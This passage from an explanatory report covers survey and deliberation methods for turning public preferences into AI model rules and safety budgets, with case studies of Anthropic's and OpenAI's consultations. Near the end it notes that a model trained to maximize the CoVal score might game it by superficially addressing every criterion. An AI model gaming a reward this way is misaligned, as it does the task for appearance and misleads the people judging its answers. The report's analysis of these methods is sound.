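With one comparison per person, a developer can find the average weights but not how much people differ. For example, half of one population might like formal answers as strongly as the other half dislikes them, while a second population splits the same way over long answers. Any comparison would divide each population 50–50, so their survey responses would look identical.

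Asking each person a second question distinguishes the two populations. In the first, someone who picks the more formal answer once will probably do so again, while in the second, one choice doesn't predict the next. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough, in principle, to recover the full distribution of weights, including small groups. A single question is also enough if it asks whether the person strongly prefers one answer, for almost any definition of "strongly".

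This is consistent with the finding that comparisons can't reveal average value, since Ge and colleagues assume that everyone's preferences have the same overall strength. A student who cares intensely about Pell Grants must then care less about other features, which shows up in other comparisons. They also assume that the developer can create a pair of answers that differ in any chosen combination of features. If some people have more at stake overall than others, the method won't detect it.

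Recovering fine detail about the distribution of weights, such as how lopsided it is, could also take enormous samples. The sample size that guarantees a given accuracy for lopsidedness grows with the square of the number of features if each person answers three comparisons, and with the eleventh power if each answers only two. These are upper limits, and a better method might need fewer people. A developer should ask each person several questions and keep their answers linked under an anonymous code, which takes little effort and preserves information that pooling destroys.

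### Reporting groups separately

The simplest way to show a hidden group's priorities is to report its answers separately, but this requires a large sample. For a percentage near 50%, the margin of error is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the group. A random sample of 1,000 people includes about 100 members of a group that makes up 10% of the public, which gives a margin of 10 percentage points. It includes only about ten members of a 1% group, which gives a margin of more than 30 points. A 5-point margin requires 400 members, or a random sample of 4,000 people for the first group and 40,000 for the second. Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans was large enough for both, but most surveys are not.

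A developer can also recruit extra members of a small group and give each of them less weight in the overall result. If 400 of 1,000 respondents come from a group that makes up 10% of the public, each of them counts as a quarter of a person and everyone else as one and a half. The overall result is then about as precise as one from 727 people chosen at random, a modest loss in exchange for a usable estimate of what the group wants. But the developer has to know in advance which groups matter and be able to find their members. Publishing results for many groups also produces false alarms, since about one comparison in 20 will look statistically significant by chance.

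Researchers can use latent class analysis to look for groups without defining them beforehand. The method assumes that respondents belong to a few unobserved classes, each with its own values, and estimates the classes and their sizes from respondents' answers. In the running example, a model with three classes could find the groups of 60, 30 and 10. This would correct the single Bradley-Terry model's mistake of putting privacy ahead of misuse prevention.

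However, the analyst has to choose the number of classes, and a model with only two would merge the ten people with other respondents. Careless answers can also produce a small class. The analyst can check the classes by fitting the model separately to random halves of the sample and seeing whether the same classes appear in both.

### Consensus across groups

Polis, an online platform on which people agree or disagree with one another's short statements, looks for groups and then for statements that all of them accept. Anthropic used it to collect public views for an experimental constitution. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the statements Polis favors as those with a high estimated chance of approval both inside and outside any given group. The usual formula multiplies the estimated approval rates of all the groups:

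score = product over groups of (number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from producing an approval rate of 0% or 100%. Because the formula multiplies the rates, one group's strong disapproval lowers the overall score. The table applies the formula to three invented statements, with everyone voting on each.

| Statement | Agree, of the 90 | Agree, of the 10 | Overall approval | Score with groups of 90 and 10 | Score with groups of 60 and 40 |
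|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make answers faster, even if minority languages suffer | 85 | 1 | 86% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Improve support for minority languages | 45 | 10 | 55% | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Put minority languages ahead of accuracy | 9 | 10 | 19% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

When the ten people form their own group, the formula ranks better language support above faster answers, although faster answers have far more support overall. The third statement scores poorly because only the ten people want it. Consensus scoring therefore gives a small group something close to a veto, but it doesn't give the group a share of the budget for priorities that others reject.

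The last column shows the scores if the software puts the ten people in a group with the 30 who care most about privacy. If 28 of those 30 agree with the first statement and 15 with the second, faster answers score more than twice as high as language support, even though nobody has changed a vote.

*It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 participants each. Polis can report only two to five groups, so it may have to merge small ones. It also builds each grouping from the previous one as votes arrive, and Gelauff could not reproduce the final groups from the voting data. He recommends that organizers run their own analysis after a conversation closes. A developer could run this analysis with several plausible groupings and rely only on statements that score well in all of them.

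Other consensus measures give a small group even more power. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) ranked policies by their approval in the least favorable group. It acknowledged that this ignores the groups' sizes, so a group of 1% can defeat a policy that everyone else supports. It proposed an alternative with one setting for how much a group's size counts and another for how much extra weight the least satisfied groups get. Choosing those settings is a value judgment, and a developer should make it before seeing which policies win.

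### Equal shares

Proportional rules give a small group a share of the budget even when nobody else wants what it wants. The method of equal shares does this for projects that need full funding. Suppose 100 people split a budget of 100 units equally, and every project costs 10 units. Ninety people support the same ten projects, and the other ten support only a language project. Those ten people can fund the language project with their combined 10 units.

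Funding projects in order of popularity would pay for all ten of the majority's projects and leave nothing for the language project. With equal shares, each majority supporter pays about 0.11 units per project, so the majority can afford nine. The other ten people each spend their full unit on the language project. *Streamlining Equal Shares* (2025) explains that the method gives every group with shared preferences voting power in proportion to its size.

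However, the guarantee covers only a share. If the language project cost 12 units, its ten supporters could not pay for it, and 10 units would be left over. A common way to use up leftover money is to repeat the calculation with slightly larger imaginary budgets until the projects use as much of the real budget as possible. In this example, the majority could afford its tenth project before the minority could afford its only one. *Streamlining Equal Shares* also warns that the repeated calculations may be impractical for large cities, though a survey with a short list should not have that problem.

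Wieliczka in Poland and Aarau in Switzerland both used the method in 2023 to allocate real money (Pournaras, 2025, *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*). Aarau combined it with a constant-sum ballot, on which 1,703 residents each divided ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The city funded 17 projects, which satisfied the preferences of 75% of voters. Funding the most popular projects first would have paid for only seven and satisfied 50% of voters.

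Supporters of expensive projects lost out. In Aarau, 12 cheaper proposals replaced the third and sixth most popular ones. Pournaras, who promotes these methods and took part in the research, considers this a fair compromise and suggests funding large projects in stages. That might not work for a safety measure that is useless until it is complete. Counting the winning projects also makes a rule that favors cheap ones look good.

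Like equal shares, Phragmén's rule is proportional. Voters receive imaginary money at a steady rate, and a project wins as soon as its supporters can pay for it. *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (Filos-Ratsikas, Gogulapati and Kalantzis, 2026) found that equal shares has stronger theoretical guarantees, but that the two rules score about equally on a numerical measure of how well they represent groups. A developer could reasonably choose whichever is easier to explain. If the developer can divide the budget freely, it may need neither rule, because averaging the points people honestly assign is already proportional.

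### When intensity misleads

Giving weight to intensity can also give a small group too much influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the Pell Grant example to show the harm of ignoring strong preferences, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Ten people who want a model to promote their political movement could give that item 70 points each, and it would count as much as an item to which ten speakers of a minority language each gave 70 points.

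A fixed budget can't show whether one person cares more than another, so someone with few interests will appear to care more about each one than someone with many. Casella and Sanchez acknowledge that there is no fully satisfactory way to compare intensity between people. Their own measure of welfare assumes that everyone's 100 points are worth the same.

A minority can also have a claim that doesn't depend on how strongly its members feel. People who speak a minority language, for example, may be entitled to accurate medical information, but a ballot that rewards strong feeling would give them less if they were resigned to poor service. Casella and Sanchez (2019) leave basic rights to the courts and use voting only to weigh preferences. A developer can similarly set minimum standards before the survey and ask the public how to divide what remains.

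## What discussion and the choice of items do to the answers

A ballot usually records what people think before they have heard anyone else's reasons. Someone in the running example who gives privacy 20 points might give it 30 after talking to a person whose medical records had leaked. The change counts as instability in a test of test-retest reliability, but if the respondent learned something from the conversation, the second answer is a better guide to what they care about.

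### Telling learning from wavering

A change between two ballots doesn't show that anyone learned anything, because people also change their answers when nothing has happened in between. A developer can separate the two by giving people the same private ballot before and after a discussion, and giving it on the same dates to a control group that doesn't take part. News and ordinary wavering affect both groups, so the analyst subtracts the control group's change:

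effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose the average for privacy rises from 26.5 to 35 points among participants and from 26.5 to 29 among controls. The participants' average rose by 8.5 points, but only 6 of those are due to the event.

An average can also stay the same while individuals move in opposite directions. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, and warns that standard measures of polarization may miss the resulting patterns. Kendall's tau between each person's two ballots is therefore worth calculating too. If tau is much lower among participants than among controls, the discussion changed people's priorities even if the average hardly moved.

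A third private ballot, some weeks or months later, shows whether the change lasted. If participants return to the control group's answers, they may only have been going along with the group. A lasting change is more likely to reflect learning, though people can remember a misleading claim as long as a true one. A short factual quiz before and after the discussion helps distinguish these cases.

Most discussion events also hand out information, which could change minds on its own. To separate the two effects, *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare* (Carman, Mallery and colleagues, 2015) compared four methods of deliberation with a control group that received only reading materials. According to AIR's *Community Forum Deliberative Methods Demonstration*, the trial assigned 1,338 people to the five groups. Compared with reading alone, deliberation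 increased participants' knowledge of medical evidence and shifted their attitudes about its importance.

Discussion doesn't always change people's answers much. In *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting*, a panel of seven people gave 441 valuations of health states and changed only 16 of them, or 3.6%, after discussion.

### CHAT: choosing alone, together and alone again

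Choosing Healthplans All Together, or CHAT, combines a constant-sum ballot with negotiation. Marion Danis, Susan Goold and colleagues designed it to let ordinary people decide what health insurance should cover. An early series of 50 sessions involved 592 residents of North Carolina (*Choosing Healthplans All Together*, 2005).

Goold, Green and colleagues (2004), in *Will Insured Citizens Give Up Benefit Coverage to Include the Uninsured?*, used it in Minnesota. Each participant had 50 pegs to place on a board of benefits, and each peg stood for about 2% of an average insurance premium. The exercise had four rounds:

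1. Each person privately chose a plan for themselves and their family.
2. Groups of three agreed on a plan.
3. The whole group, of 8 to 15 people, agreed on a plan for the community.
4. Each person privately chose a plan for their family again.

After making their choices, participants spun a roulette wheel and drew cards describing an illness or accident, which showed them what their plan would and wouldn't pay for.

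Participants could spend two pegs on the board to insure every uninsured child in Minnesota, or four to insure the uninsured adults too. This option was of no direct use to most of them, since about 97% had insurance. Statewide, 6% of people were uninsured. The article's abstract gives 282 participants in 29 groups, while its methods section gives 322 in 31.

| Choice | Private, before | Group | Private, after |
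|---|---|---|---|
| Insure nobody (no pegs) | 46% | 0% | 34% |
| Insure children (two pegs) | 32% | 24% | 35% |
| Insure children and adults (four pegs) | 22% | 76% | 31% |
| Average number of pegs | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Private support for covering at least the children rose from 54% to 66%. Fifty-six people switched from no coverage to some, more than a 12-point rise requires, so roughly 20 must have switched the other way. Those who switched to covering the uninsured generally offset this by trimming other benefits rather than dropping them.

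The last row matters most for a developer. The groups spent more than twice as many pegs on the uninsured as individuals had, but in the final private ballots people moved only about a fifth of the way toward the group figure. Some of the gap probably arose because people were asked to choose for their families when alone and for the community when together. To isolate the effect of discussion, a developer would need to ask the same question in every round.

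In *Swiss-CHAT*, Hurst, Schindler and colleagues (2018) ran a similar exercise with 175 people in 12 groups across Switzerland. Before the discussion, many participants left whole services out of their plans. Every group covered the first three services in the table, but most left out care for problems that affect quality of life but aren't severely disabling.

| Choice | Private, before | Group | Private, after |
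|---|---|---|---|
| No coverage for complex chronic illness | 23% | 0% | 7% |
| No coverage for sexual and reproductive care | 17% | 0% | 10% |
| No coverage for short-term problems | 18% | 0% | 13% |
| Higher level of rehabilitation | 35% | 50% | 35% |

Complex chronic illness, such as heart failure, needs a lot of care but affects a minority of people at any one time. Most participants who had left it out added it and kept it when they chose alone again. Support for better rehabilitation, by contrast, rose in the group round and then returned exactly to its starting level. Recording only the group's plan would have made these two changes look equally lasting.

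Participants may have made the first change because they learned something about insurance. Before the exercise, 80% said the main purpose of insurance was to pay for everyday care, and 20% said it was to protect against catastrophic costs. Afterward, 70% chose catastrophic costs. The accident and illness cards could also have produced this shift by keeping disasters on people's minds, and only a later ballot could show whether it lasted.

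Discussion doesn't always favor the smaller items. In *Moving towards social inclusion*, Tugendhaft, Christofides and colleagues (2023) used CHAT with 63 people in rural South Africa, giving each person 35 stickers. The median for noncommunicable diseases rose from 9 stickers to 17 in the group round and stayed there afterward. The median for child health fell from 2 stickers to 1 in the group round, then returned to 2. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, and with only seven groups, they could easily be due to chance.

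The Minnesota, Swiss and South African exercises had no control group that skipped the discussion, so the effect of the discussion can't be separated from the effects of the cards, the manual and a second attempt at the ballot. Goold and Danis, who took part in the Swiss study, may also benefit from paid licenses for CHAT. The evidence is still useful because the private ballots before and after the group round show how much of each compromise people kept.

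### Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll is more like a conventional survey. A sample meant to represent the public fills in a questionnaire, reads briefing materials, discusses proposals in small groups, questions experts, and then fills in the same questionnaire again.

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a community forum on chatbots over a weekend in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 controls who only answered the two surveys. Participants discussed 38 proposals and rated most of them from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). The table includes the largest effect in each country, with one German result for comparison.

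| Proposal | Country | Participants' change | Controls' change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Same | United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |
| Same | Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 (not significant) |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can delete them | Spain | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
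| Rely mainly on sources from the user's national organizations | Germany | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |

After discussion, participants in Brazil, the United States and Germany all moved about one point against the secret use of past conversations. The control groups, who had no discussion, moved half as far in Germany and more than a third as far in the United States, so discussion does not account for the whole change in those two countries.

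The German result on national sources is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the effect comes from the controls becoming less favorable. The participants also started 0.7 points below the controls, so both groups may simply have drifted back toward a common average.

Across 36 proposals and four countries, 30 of 144 effects were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about seven, so the discussions did change some opinions, but on most proposals in most countries they had no detectable effect. The significance tests may also be too generous. People who talk to each other stop being independent, and the reported t-tests treat them as if they were. If 10% of the variation in final answers lay between groups of ten, the 393 American participants would tell a developer only about as much as 207 people who had never met:

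393 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1) = 207

Goold and colleagues corrected their final round for this kind of clustering.

Some people who appeared to change their minds were forming an opinion for the first time. Among German participants, support for letting informed users have romantic relationships with chatbots rose from 26% to 37%, while opposition stayed at about 50%. The share who didn't know fell from 13% to 5%, and fewer people placed themselves in the middle. Participants also seem to have learned about the subject. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points.

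Weighting can't fully correct for differences in who agreed to take part. Only 39% of the people invited to the discussions took part, compared with 74% of those asked to be controls. A weekend of talking about chatbots probably attracts people who are more interested in the subject. Chang and colleagues say the results generalize to each country's population, which seems too strong. In Germany, participants and controls differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the discussions began.

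Several companies have since adopted the method. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, where 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before finalizing an action. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026), they also wanted agents to adapt to their culture by asking about it rather than inferring it from their location or language.

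A month earlier, the same lab polled 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado on AI regulation, again with control groups (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). A sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the poll could detect only a very large shift among the Coloradans.

Participants in the 2023 forum rated each proposal separately, so the results don't show which proposals people would put first. A developer could keep the briefings, discussions and control group, and replace the ratings with a constant-sum or best-worst ballot.

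### Opinions that change from day to day

In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Many of the teams found that public opinion changed often, "even day-to-day", according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI concluded that such a process should be thorough enough to capture values that are hard to change and repeated often enough to detect real changes in opinion.

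OpenAI gave no figures for these shifts, and changes over a single day seem more likely to reflect wavering than new values. In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, people departed from their usual answers on controversial cases even without discussion. Running a survey more often would not fix this, and a developer that revised its model's rules after each round might be reacting to noise. Repeating the ballot with the same people a few days apart, before discussion, would show how large a change has to be before a developer should respond to it.

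Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI and more supportive of how models behaved. If organizers recruit online for one session and through community groups for the next, the results could differ even if nobody has changed their mind.

Discussion also makes it harder to include some of the people whose views are most often missing. A developer can translate a ballot, but people in a discussion need a shared language or a good interpreter. One of OpenAI's teams, from the Philippine news organization Rappler, struggled to transcribe discussions in Tagalog and other Filipino languages because speech recognition tools worked poorly for them. The Swiss study excluded people who didn't speak the local language well enough to deliberate.

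Discussion didn't remove strong disagreements either. In every session, the Collective Dialogues team found a small group who thought it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. This group strongly disliked the results of majority voting. The team instead looked for guidelines with broad support, and every guideline it produced with American participants had the backing of more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike.

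### Who controls the list

Someone has to decide what people discuss and vote on. In Switzerland, the researchers consulted doctors, politicians and patient representatives, then organized the board by health condition instead of by type of service, such as drugs or tests. Participants could therefore give up coverage for short-term problems but couldn't give up expensive drugs for every condition. In South Africa, the researchers had planned to give participants a budget of stickers covering 60% of the board, but cut this to 52% to force harder choices.

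Merging items can reverse a result. Suppose an organizer in the running example decides that misuse prevention and privacy are both about safety and merges them, and people value the merged item at the sum of the two old weights.

| Item | Naming one item, before | Naming one item, after | Constant-sum average, before | Constant-sum average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 0% | 34.5 | 34.5 |
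| Misuse prevention | 0% | – | 27.5 | – |
| Privacy | 30% | – | 26.5 | – |
| Safety (merged) | – | 90% | – | 54 |
| Minority-language support | 10% | 10% | 11.5 | 11.5 |

When people name one item, accuracy drops from first place to no votes. Its average win rate in pairwise comparison falls from 87% to about 48%, counting ties as half a win. Constant-sum does better because accuracy keeps its 34.5 points, but only if respondents add the old weights together. The developer also can't use the merged item to decide how to divide the safety money between misuse prevention and privacy.

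Removing an item can change the ranking of those that remain. If the organizer drops minority-language support and everyone spreads the points they gave it over the other items in proportion, the averages become 39.7 for accuracy, 30.1 for misuse prevention and 30.2 for privacy. Misuse prevention loses its narrow lead over privacy, and the results no longer show that ten people wanted something else.

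No format protects against these choices, because they are made before anyone sees the ballot. Moderators need to remove spam and duplicates, as they did in Anthropic's exercise, but a developer can publish every item the moderators merged or removed, with the reason. The developer can also let respondents write in a missing priority and give points to it. If many people use that option, the list is incomplete.

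Wording can bias a result even when the list is complete, as Liang and colleagues found when they changed the labels on life values. In the Meta forum, every proposal about past conversations described chatbots using them "to offer the best user experience". The briefing materials included arguments on both sides, but the question itself mentioned only a benefit. Comparison with the control group can't correct for this, because that group read the same wording.

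Briefing materials need similar care because they can influence everyone in the room. Outside academics and nonprofits checked the 2025 forum's materials for balance and accuracy. Ideally, reviewers should include people who disagree with the sponsoring companies, because sponsors have trouble noticing an omission that suits them all.

### Private ballots and negotiated answers

In a group discussion, a few people can sway the rest. Tugendhaft and colleagues warn that stronger voices can drown out dissent and that social pressure can undermine a discussion. Stanford's online platform tries to limit this by managing the speaking queue, prompting quiet participants and stepping in when people are uncivil. This makes speaking time more equal, but a confident or well-informed speaker can still persuade a group in two minutes.

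A private ballot after the discussion offers some protection from social pressure, because nobody else has to know whether a person gave in. Persuasion still affects the ballot, as it should. A developer can look for the influence of particular speakers by assigning people to groups at random and checking how much the final ballots differ between groups. If some groups' ballots differ widely after everyone has read the same materials, the discussion probably mattered more than the arguments in the briefing.

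Negotiated answers also depend on how people are grouped. Suppose the 100 people in the running example form ten groups of ten, each with six people from the largest group, three who put privacy first and one who puts minority-language support first. If each group adopts its majority's preferred budget, all ten groups give language support 5 points, so the average is 5. If the ten people who put language support first form one group instead, that group gives it 70 points and the other nine give it 5, so the average is 11.5. Private ballots would average 11.5 under either grouping, provided the discussion changed nobody's mind.

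But real groups don't simply impose the majority's view. In Minnesota, 46% of individuals initially spent nothing on the uninsured, yet every group spent something. Participants argued that anyone could lose a job, that vulnerable people such as children and the elderly needed care, and that insured people already pay when others can't. Those reasons could help a developer write a rule that people on both sides understand, and a tally of private ballots would not have recorded them.

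A negotiated answer can also show what people would accept. Only 41% of the Minnesotans' final private choices about the uninsured matched their group's choice, the lowest agreement on any benefit. Yet 89% said they would abide by the group's plan, and nearly all thought the group had reached it fairly. For a safety budget, the private ballots are the better source of weights, since the groups' figure for the uninsured was almost double what individuals chose afterward. For a rule that will apply to everyone, it may be more useful to know whether people would accept a compromise they didn't choose, which a developer can ask directly on the final private ballot.

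## From public answers to model rules and safety budgets

After a consultation, the developer's staff have to turn people's answers into rules or a budget. They decide which answers to discard, how much support an answer needs and how to reword what people wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI have described three exercises in enough detail to show how much these decisions affect the result.

### Anthropic's public constitution

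In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organizers used the answers. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, but the organizers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

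Participants used Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each, and submitted 1,127 statements, of which moderators kept 275. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and statements that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as one that AI should report illegal activity.

The organizers ranked the remaining statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the approval rates of the opinion groups Polis finds, two in this case. They then accepted statements from the top down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, because they thought a document of similar length was less likely to cause problems in training. This target set the cutoff at a score of 0.723. A statement reached it if about 85% of each group agreed, but 84%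 in both groups was too low.

Staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two possible answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic then trained two models in the same way, one with the public constitution and one with the company's own.

About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The resulting models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and school math, and raters found them about equally helpful. The models' Elo scores for harm differed by 22 points, equivalent to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. The article labels this measure harmlessness in its text and harmfulness in its table, so it's unclear which model raters judged less harmful.

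The clearest difference was in social bias. The model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories tested, and the improvement for disability was comparatively large. That fits the public's emphasis on accessibility, but the two constitutions differed in many ways, so the experiment can't link the improvement to any one principle.

The models also handled controversial questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But the public-constitution model declined questions of political opinion more often, which made its answers 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans at every point on the political spectrum. People who want an impartial model may not want one that shares their opinions, so how closely a model's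 answers match public opinion is a poor test of whether it follows the public's rules.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far a model trained this way follows any specific principle. The organizers also accepted each statement independently and weighted them all equally, so the votes gave no guidance on conflicts between, say, helpfulness and caution, leaving the model to resolve them.

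*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This description is slightly unfair, because a bare majority could not get a statement past the cutoff and either group could block one. But speakers of a minority language who were spread across both groups would have had no veto.

The exercise is now mainly of historical interest. In 2024, Anthropic added one of its principles, on respecting people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company's later, much larger consultations asked people about their hopes and fears for AI instead of asking them to vote on rules.

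Researchers have meanwhile collected data from more countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and released a dataset of 233,319 comparisons of model answers. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) built a preference dataset from the nationally representative Integrated Values Survey instead of running a new ballot. This solves much of the sampling problem, but someone still has to work out what a person's general values imply for a chatbot.

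### OpenAI's ranked answers

When OpenAI published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* in February 2025, it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. In its main study that year, about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

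OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, to compare people's rankings with the company's rules. People's rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers placed in the same order, a random ranking would average 50%, so 80% is three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Part of the agreement may not be due to the written rules. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it read vague passages. A different model might have interpreted the same rules differently. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

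OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed rules. In the first, a reasoning model suggested changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would value attention to indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this, but reading every response by hand would be impractical with a much larger sample. Neither method included asking participants whether they wanted the proposed rules.

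After internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording of one adopted change, which clarified the rule more than it changed its direction. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" that didn't exploit the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group. The new rule allowed such content for "an unspecified or broad audience" and specified that this applied to any politician, party or campaign.

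The public had less success with bigger changes. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individualized targeting. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI said fitted its earlier intentions but needed more work on safeguards. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account of both decisions.

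OpenAI may have been right on both points. Someone who likes a tailored campaign message in one conversation may not have considered what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. OpenAI acknowledged that participants judged behaviors without weighing trade-offs between principles; for example, they judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. But the company could also use this limitation to justify overruling almost any result it disliked. If a developer expects a trade-off to decide the matter, it should include that trade-off in the survey.

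Staff also make the final decision on changes to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI, anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final version. Changes come from public feedback, problems that staff find, new safety policies and new products. The company was less likely to adopt public proposals that affected its highest-level rules. A developer could make a consultation more meaningful by announcing beforehand which rules are open to change and how much support a change would need.

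### CoVal: rating what an answer should do

A ranking shows which answer someone preferred, but not why. In the same 2025 study, OpenAI also asked people to rate criteria for a good answer, and published the results in January 2026. Participants rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). A positive rating meant the model should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant it should avoid it, and the size of the number showed how much the person cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

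After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another. To score an answer with it, OpenAI calculates a contribution for each criterion that the answer meets:

contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

It adds up the contributions and divides by the highest total an answer could achieve. Suppose a question about tax policy has these three invented criteria:

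| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present both sides | 6 | 16 | 12 |
| Recommend one side | −4 | 16 | −8 |
| Cite a study (written in by one person) | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The best possible total is 22, for an answer that presents both sides and cites a study without recommending a side. An answer that only presents both sides gets 12 out of 22, or 55%.

The fourth root gives individual participants a lot of influence. In the example, a criterion that one person rated 10 counts almost as much as one that 16 people gave an average of 6. Adding up the ratings instead would give totals of 10 and 96. The fourth root helps people with unusual concerns, but it also rewards anyone who writes in a demand and gives it a 10, since the other participants have no chance to rate it down. As with quadratic votes, strong ratings for and against a criterion can cancel out.

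The short version, CoVal-core, usually has four criteria per prompt. A language model and human reviewers merge similar criteria, then choose the highest-rated ones that don't conflict. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the result often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among participants. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion asking for Islamic context and another asking the model to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, but the short version includes neither. The short version also counts its criteria equally, which discards how much people cared about each one.

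To test the scores, OpenAI recruited 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Each person ranked three answers per prompt, for up to 20 prompts from a set of 140. One was the answer that the original participants had liked best. The other two were rewritten versions of it, one to meet more of the criteria and one only to be clearer and more helpful.

When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Disagreement among people limits how high this figure can go, because no single score can predict everyone's choice. If 65% of people preferred one answer in every pair, a score that always identified the majority's favorite would be right only 65% of the time.

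The scores did better at predicting the group's average ranking. They matched the group's order on 75% of pairs with the full version and 76% with the short one (Kendall's tau of about 0.50 and 0.52). On the four original answers, agreement was only 61% and 58%, even though people had written and rated the criteria after seeing those answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare.

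The short version did as well as the full one in this test, but that doesn't show it represents minorities equally well. An average ranking also favors widespread views, so the test could detect little of what a small group lost when its criteria were dropped.

OpenAI presents CoVal mainly as a tool for research and for diagnosing differences between models. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model trained to maximize the score might produce long answers that address every criterion superficially. They add that a higher score isn't always better, because some criteria may conflict with principles such as safety.

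### What the four formats would have added

Participants in these exercises could agree with every statement or give every criterion a 10. Ranking answers forced a choice between complete answers, not between principles. Each of the four formats would have provided a different part of the missing information about how participants prioritize principles.

Anthropic could have used a constant-sum question to find out how much weight to give each part of the public constitution. Dividing 100 points among 95 ideas would leave about one point for each, so the organizers would first have had to group the ideas into perhaps eight themes, such as impartiality and accessibility. Each theme's share of the points could then have determined how often training used its principles. Huang and colleagues mention weighting principles by consensus score instead, but those scores measure how widely people agree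 with a principle, not how much it matters to them. Almost everyone might agree that a chatbot should be friendly without considering it a priority.

Best-worst scaling could have covered all 95 ideas individually. If each of the 1,002 participants had answered 15 sets of five, each idea would have appeared about 790 times. This would have separated the ideas that people considered essential from those they merely approved of.

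Pairwise comparison would have suited the conflicts OpenAI used to explain its refusals. The survey could have asked whether giving adults the content they request should take priority over preventing emotional reliance on chatbots. If all 1,000 participants had answered this question, the margin of error would have been about 3 percentage points. OpenAI could then no longer have said that participants hadn't considered the trade-off, though the answer would not have settled how to design the safeguards.

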